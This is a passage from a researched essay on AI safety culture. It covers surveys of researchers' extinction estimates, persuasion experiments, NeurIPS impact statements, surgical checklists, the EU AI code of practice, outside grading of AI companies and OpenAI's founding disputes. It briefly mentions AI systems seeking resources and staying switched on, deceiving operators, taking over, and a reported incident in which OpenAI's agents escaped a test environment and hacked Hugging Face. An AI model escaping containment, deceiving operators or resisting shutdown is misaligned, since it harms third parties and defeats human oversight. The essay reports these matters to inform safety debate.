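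Filan called joining the AI companies the "inside game" and pressing them from outside the "outside game", which is mostly how environmentalists deal with oil companies. He wanted a balance and found it hard to tell which works better. Holly Elmore, who favours public campaigning, thought that the insiders' private deals had probably done more harm than good. The best evidence against her view would be a list of decisions changed by employees who were worried about safety, but most such decisions are confidential, and the people who know about them may have signed contracts not to talk.

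## What AI researchers believe and what changes their minds

Signatures on open letters are poor evidence of what AI researchers believe, since people signed the 2023 pause letter while disagreeing with much of it. Surveys are more direct evidence, but their results seem to conflict. In one, most respondents thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, only about 3 per cent named extinction as their greatest worry.

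### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two of these surveys. In 2022 the project wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17 per cent. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, offering each $50, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

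Both surveys asked people to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of extremely bad. In 2023 the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

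Each respondent in 2023 also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two asked how likely AI was to cause this, one at any time and the other within a hundred years, and the median answer to each was 5 per cent. The third asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third question should have had a lower median than the other two. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

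Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. In 2023, respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes nevertheless stayed at 5 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest, so the change in the sample probably does not explain these results.

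The share of survey respondents who thought society should give safety research more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the rise came between 2016 and 2022, when the Future of Life Institute published its Asilomar AI Principles and AI also became much more capable. The surveys cannot separate the two influences.

Researchers who wanted more safety research did not necessarily want less capabilities research. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. The survey also described Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they want. Just over half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important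 in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Another edition followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

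### Whether the 5 per cent means anything

Some AI researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tom Dietterich, who held one of the institute's 2015 safety grants but declined to take the 2023 survey. He thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion if people must first assume that very powerful machines will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about AI risk.

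AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the concern that worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment.

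That makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may be a guess that feels suitably small. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw the odds of some other rare events first.

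AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, but the surveys are precise enough to refute the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk of extinction seriously.

### Probability, worry and duty

Few researchers named extinction in the University College London (UCL) survey that Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam and her colleagues asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk got 3.4 per cent.

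A further 4 per cent worried about aligning or controlling AI, 2 per cent about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1 per cent about humans losing the power to make decisions. Even if no answer was counted twice, these concerns and existential risk together make up only about a tenth of the answers. The sample may also be less representative than Grace's, because AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4 per cent for a 2025 survey that appears to be this one.

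For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

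These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. Grace asked for a probability, and even a small probability of extinction can be alarming. The UCL team asked for the greatest worry, so a researcher who feared extinction but feared misinformation slightly more would count only under misinformation. Field asked what researchers in general ought to care about, and a person can think researchers should care about a risk without worrying about it themselves.

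A yes-or-no question can hide small probabilities too. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent might agree or disagree, depending on how they interpret "plausibly".

Field's question comes closest to the subject of safety culture, but it was also the easiest to agree with because respondents did not have to say what they would give up. Thousands of people signed the 2015 open letter, which did not require them to say this either.

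### How much depends on who answers

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a private meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Half thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033.

Other groups have given very different numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of people who came to a discussion at Harvard University.

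| Who answered | Median estimate | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same project | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| 1,321 authors of AI research, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no date |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |
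| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by "unimpeded" AI advances |

The wording accounts for some of these differences, but most of them probably come from selection. People who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of preventing it, and the organisers of the February meeting invited people because they worked on existential risk. The table doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry more, because they may have learned about it because they were already worried.

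The same caution applies to company employees who speak in public. They chose to come forward, so nobody can tell from their statements how many of their colleagues agree. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from September 2026, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a similar figure for the next ten years alone.

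*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and, to get better answers, had them rate mainly the kinds of risk they know about. They estimated how severe the harm might be over five years. A short period makes forecasts more careful, but an expert who expects superintelligence in 2040 could answer without considering it.

### Attempts to change minds

Field thinks many AI researchers are sceptical of safety concerns because they have not come across the arguments for them. Only 21 per cent of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems to seek resources and stay switched on, whatever their goals.

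Those more familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent believed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the links were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

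It is also unclear whether people became worried before or after they read about safety, since worried people have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. They knew the terms and were by far the most worried, so even this small group could have produced part of the correlation.

Field tested the effect of reading more directly. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four short texts:

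- an essay by Russell on why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals;
- a warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

People rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and people who had read very different texts responded similarly. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which may be too little to change anyone's mind. Several readers complained that what they read simply extended a trend line into the future.

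Longer conversations have at least shown what researchers object to. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk from AI, and asked what they thought. Field drew on 42 of these interviews to write the survey's statements, including the one about turning AI off. Gates and Collin Burns also tested which introductory readings researchers found persuasive. Field reports that machine-learning researchers preferred pieces that were written for them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, and that were more technical than philosophical.

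This supports Baum's advice about trusted messengers and McLean's interviewees' complaint about abstract arguments. But although Field's respondents rated Russell's essay the most convincing of the four, it did not shift their views measurably more than the others did.

Well-informed people can still disagree widely after sustained argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants were supposed to persuade one another as well as make forecasts. The AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

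Progress in AI has changed researchers' minds more visibly than any of these efforts, at least about timing. Experts keep having to revise their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

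After ChatGPT's release, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected powerful AI sooner but did not think it more dangerous. This suggests a limit to what demonstrations of AI's abilities can achieve, though two of McLean's specialists put their hopes in them. Researchers might react differently to seeing a system misbehave than to seeing it succeed. Reuters reports that the wider public has been especially alarmed since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

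### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Many critics of the surveys also think that talk of extinction does harm. Van Erven told Scientific American that people use it as a "smokescreen" to draw attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues". These critics argue that discrimination, loss of privacy and poor working conditions already affect people, and that time spent on superintelligence leaves legislators and journalists less time for these problems. A company may even prefer to discuss the distant danger, because that costs less than fixing a product it already sells.

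There is little sign of this displacement in researchers' own views. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the survey's eleven scenarios by how many respondents expressed extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. The UCL survey found the same order of priorities. The more serious version of the complaint is that existential risk takes up too much of the money, news coverage or legislative time, and neither survey can test that.

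Grace replies that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". This argument is most convincing when one precaution addresses several concerns. For example, a company that tests its models thoroughly before release may catch both an unfair hiring tool and a system that deceives its operators. The argument is less convincing when applied to a research funder who has a fixed budget and must choose between projects.

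Attention to present harms can also shift responsibility away from developers. Karanam found that nearly a quarter of the UCL answers mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use, often without specifying who would do what. She notes that this emphasis fits technology optimists' calls to regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed. Researchers who think the danger begins when other people get access to a model have less reason to change how they build models.

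The two sets of worries overlap more than the dispute suggests. Of the 59 safety leaders in the February 2026 survey, 73 per cent wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the 59 leaned slightly against putting more resources into work on the danger of AI taking over by itself. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts, who named democratic backsliding and disruption to jobs among their main concerns. They also feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, which would weaken protection against both present and future harms.

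Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower than the technology improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

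This avoids making people choose between present and future harms, since a hospital or power company that can withstand a cyberattack is safer whoever or whatever carries it out. The weak point is the assumption about pace, because slow adoption limits what AI can do for an organisation but does not protect it from a system that somebody else runs, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

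Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Any such automation would happen first inside the companies that build the models, where outside institutions have the least influence and the developers' own caution matters most.

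## Rules that oblige people to consider harm

Severin Field's experiment reached only researchers who chose to answer his email, but a rule can reach people who would never choose to read about AI safety. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every author to describe the good and harm their work might do. Some research funders and the European Union have since tried other requirements. People can write a document to satisfy a rule without caring about the harm they describe in it.

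### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The organisers wanted each paper to cover its ethical aspects and its future effects on society, both good and bad. They were less clear about whether a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another warned that the conference might reject papers for ethical reasons.

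*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Researchers in effect opted out in about 10 per cent of papers. The share was 25 per cent for theoretical papers, where opting out was allowed, so three-quarters of those papers included a statement that the researchers could have skipped.

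Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Words such as "positive" appeared 4.6 times in an average statement, and words such as "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, because an author who denies any negative effects also uses the word "negative". Nanayakkara and her colleagues read 300 statements closely and found some that mentioned only benefits. Others argued that the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on how people used the work. Many described technical weaknesses, such as a guarantee that fails if an assumption is wrong, without discussing who might get hurt. A few did much better, including one that examined how the paper's method could be used in parole decisions.

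The incentives favoured bland statements, because an author who described a serious danger gave reviewers a reason to worry about the paper and gained nothing. Authors also wrote the statements after completing the research. If they discovered a harm while writing, they could disclose it or withdraw the paper, but it was too late to design the study differently.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The respondents tended to see the statement as a "burden", and most spent less than two hours on it. They were unsure how anyone would assess it and wanted examples to follow. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with how short the statements were.

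The next year's organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. They had concluded from a survey of authors and discussions at a workshop that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. One question on the checklist was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Most of the others were about good scientific practice, such as whether other people could reproduce the results.

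Ashurst and colleagues think one year with little guidance was too short to show what impact statements could achieve. Some authors investigated ethical problems thoroughly, which suggests that the requirement made at least a few people think. But nobody compared them with similar authors who had no statement to write, so they may have been thoughtful already. It is also unknown whether any of them later chose a different project.

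NeurIPS still uses the checklist, which it bases partly on a code of ethics that covers the effects of research on society and the environment. In recent versions, authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, answering yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify the answer. The organisers reject any paper submitted without one, but answering "no" is not normally a reason for rejection, so an author can complete the checklist without thinking about the question for long. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) also recruited ethics reviewers and began to require "Responsible AI" information in a standard format with every new dataset.

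### Holding back the money at Stanford

Stanford University tried to fix the problems of timing and incentives with its Ethics and Society Review (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and society review*, 2021). University ethics boards already check risks to people who take part in experiments, but generally not risks to everybody else. Under the Stanford scheme, applicants to a large AI grant programme described the risks their project posed to society and committed to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then replied and could ask for changes. The researchers received no money until they had completed the process.

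This differs from the NeurIPS rule in three ways that should matter. The researchers had not yet started their project, so they could still change the plan. Someone who knew about ethics or social science responded to them. And they got the grant later if their statement was careless, but honesty did not count against the project's scientific merit.

After the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded to a survey felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. All of them were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people a project would affect, possible misuse, and datasets that represented some groups poorly.

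These results are more encouraging than those from NeurIPS, but they are self-reported. The sample was small, so the true share of researchers who felt an influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and a researcher may count a new paragraph in a proposal as a change of design. The panel also had an advantage missing in frontier AI, where a company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to satisfy.

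### Checklists in surgery

Surgeons follow a similar rule, and its effects are easier to measure because complications appear within weeks. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist that an operating team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks whether the patient has had antibiotics, and counts the sponges and needles. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role, which makes it easier for junior staff to speak up later.

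Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed more than 3,700 patients before the hospitals adopted the list and more than 3,900 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

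The study had no comparison group, so other improvements over the same months may have contributed. Staff also knew researchers were watching them. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance, although complications there clearly declined.

The same researchers asked staff about teamwork and safety before and after the change. Attitudes improved only slightly on average, but they improved most at the hospitals where complications fell most. This is some of the best evidence that real concern can grow alongside a compulsory procedure. However, it comes from only eight hospitals, and it is unclear whether using the list made staff take safety more seriously or whether they used it properly because they had already begun to.

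A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. They reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

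The study does not prove that the lists did nothing. Its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death. It does rule out anything like the near-halving of 2009, and researchers have offered several explanations for the difference:

- **Staff only ticked the boxes.** Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped to found the study of medical errors, thought the likeliest reason was that many teams had not really used the list. Hospitals had to report compliance, and it is easy to report.
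- **There was less to gain.** Ontario's death rate was already below that of the eight hospitals, and its surgeons may have been taking many of the listed steps.
- **Three months was too short.** Teams need training and practice before they change how they talk to one another.
- **The first result was too good.** Without a comparison group, the 2009 study may have credited the list with improvements that had other causes.

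Later research makes the last explanation less convincing as a complete account. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a trial in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the list in a random order, to separate its effect from other improvements over time. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but that could have been due to chance. The list can therefore prevent harm, at least where researchers and local staff introduce it carefully.

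A study in South Carolina suggests that commitment is the missing factor. Hospitals there could volunteer for a long programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their teams. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) found that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while it rose slightly elsewhere in the state. Hospitals that volunteer and persist probably care more about safety to begin with, which makes the study weaker evidence for the checklist itself but more relevant to Baum's prediction that the same rule will work better among people who accept its purpose.

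The surgical list also has advantages that an AI developer's form lacks. Each item is a specific action that doctors already know to be useful, and a team can see whether its patients recover. A NeurIPS author has to predict harm that may occur years later in somebody else's product, and will seldom find out whether the prediction was right.

### "Healthy risk culture" in the European code

The European Union has gone further by making culture part of its rules for frontier AI companies. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's section on systemic risk.

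Under Measure 8.3, companies promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to ensure that the people responsible for managing these risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The code gives seven examples of signs that a company has such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
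3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

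The fourth and fifth signs are the most informative, because they concern what employees think and do. A company can easily announce a policy, but it is harder to get staff to use a reporting channel they distrust. But the company would normally conduct the survey itself, and frightened employees may doubt that it is anonymous. The seven signs are also only examples, so a company that lacks one of them has not necessarily broken its promise.

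Two related measures strengthen the promise. The first requires companies to assign responsibility for managing risks and, separately, for monitoring how well they are managed. The executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development. NASA's safety staff lacked this kind of independence. The second requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

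The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, offers guidance on all three measures. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, where the Commission saw the greatest need for clarification, and covers culture in less depth. Regulators can check an organisation chart more easily than people's attitudes, so they may end up enforcing the structure and hoping that the culture follows.

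The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but have to show in some other way that they do. Most of the smaller signatories have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

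The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, the percentage is the higher figure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* explains that the office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. The channel gives regulators information about a company's culture that does not come from its managers.

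The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was covering the harder case of incidents at AI labs. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Investigators can ask specific questions about an incident, and the answers may reveal whether staff had raised concerns beforehand and what managers did about them.

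There are few regulators. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100. By comparison, INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site.

### Grading the companies from outside

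Several organisations already grade AI companies on how seriously they take danger. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. Safety frameworks are policies in which companies state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The paper scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

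Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

Three criteria dealt with culture. The first was the tone set by leaders, on which Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10. On the second, whether awareness of risk was part of everyday work, eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. The chipmaker Nvidia did best, with 75 per cent, for plans that included regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. On the third, whether staff could speak up, Anthropic and G42 both scored 90 per cent. Anthropic earned its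 score partly by promising an anonymous way to report breaches and protection from retaliation, which some whistleblower laws now also provide.

Graders had little evidence for some of these scores. Anthropic received its 50 per cent for everyday risk awareness because it promised regular training in information security. That training is sensible, but an employee can learn to recognise a fraudulent email without thinking about superintelligence. xAI received the same score partly for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

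Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a short document could score worse than a careless one with a long document. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report even though it had committed to sharing such results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores can also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had graded.

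The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, with 37 indicators. They based their grades on public documents, test results, news of the companies' conduct, and answers to a questionnaire the institute sent to the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Mistral came last, although it had signed the European code.

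| Company | SaferAI's overall framework score | Index: safety frameworks | Index: governance and accountability | Index: existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C- | D |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's readiness for AI that could threaten humanity. Every company scored lower on it than on its safety framework or its governance, unless it had failed those too. The panel's views affect these grades. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Stuart Russell, one of the panel's experts, signed its call for one. A company whose leaders doubt that AI could cause extinction is unlikely to get a high grade from them.

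Other findings depend less on such opinions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. At the same time, with American and European deadlines approaching, several of the companies published fuller frameworks, though the institute found that these sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

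The Index also found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. Employees who hear about such a case learn more from it than from the policy.

Neither SaferAI nor the institute surveyed the companies' staff or watched them work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The grades also do not measure what employees believe. AI companies have not given outside graders access comparable to that of INPO's inspectors, who could watch crews at work, so the graders rely mostly on written material.

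### Safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting something as a contribution to safety when it does little or nothing to reduce danger. It can be deliberate, but a company may also believe what it says.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a way to detect one form of it. In *Safetywashing*, they gave many AI models a range of tests, calculated a single score for each model's general ability, and checked how closely the results of popular safety tests followed that score. Several followed it closely, so a company could make a model more capable in the ordinary way and announce the higher "safety" result as progress on safety. Results on other tests, such as some for bias, did not rise with ability, so those tests measured something separate.

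Safetywashing is harder to detect in a company's culture, because sincere and cynical companies can write the same framework. How a company behaves under pressure is better evidence. If a framework has never delayed a release, the models may have been safe enough, or the company may have adjusted its limits to fit its plans. Outsiders can't tell which without the internal test results and the record of who objected.

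Insincere documents can still be useful. Employees can quote a published promise to their managers, and regulators can enforce it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives company lawyers a reason to weaken their commitments by replacing "will" with "may". The European code limits such weakening somewhat, because signatories must cover a fixed set of subjects in their frameworks and explain every change.

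## OpenAI, from safety charter to staff warnings

Outsiders know an unusual amount about how OpenAI behaves under pressure, because its founders fell out and went to court. Their private emails became evidence, and in spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard several of the company's past and present leaders testify about one another.

### Building AI because others would

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* also includes his proposal from a month later for a laboratory that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would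 settle difficult questions about its use. Researchers could earn a lot, but the amount would not depend on what they built.

This reasoning turns fear of AI into a reason to build it. It assumes that nobody can stop the technology and that one more competitor will not make the others hurry. In his email, Altman gave no argument for the first assumption and did not mention the second.

Musk sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had accused him of favouring his own species over AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk had mainly wanted to beat Google and had sought more than half of a for-profit version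 of OpenAI. In the questions reported in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

The founders feared one another as well as Google. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", including one run by him. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control of the company if he died, Musk suggested passing it to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

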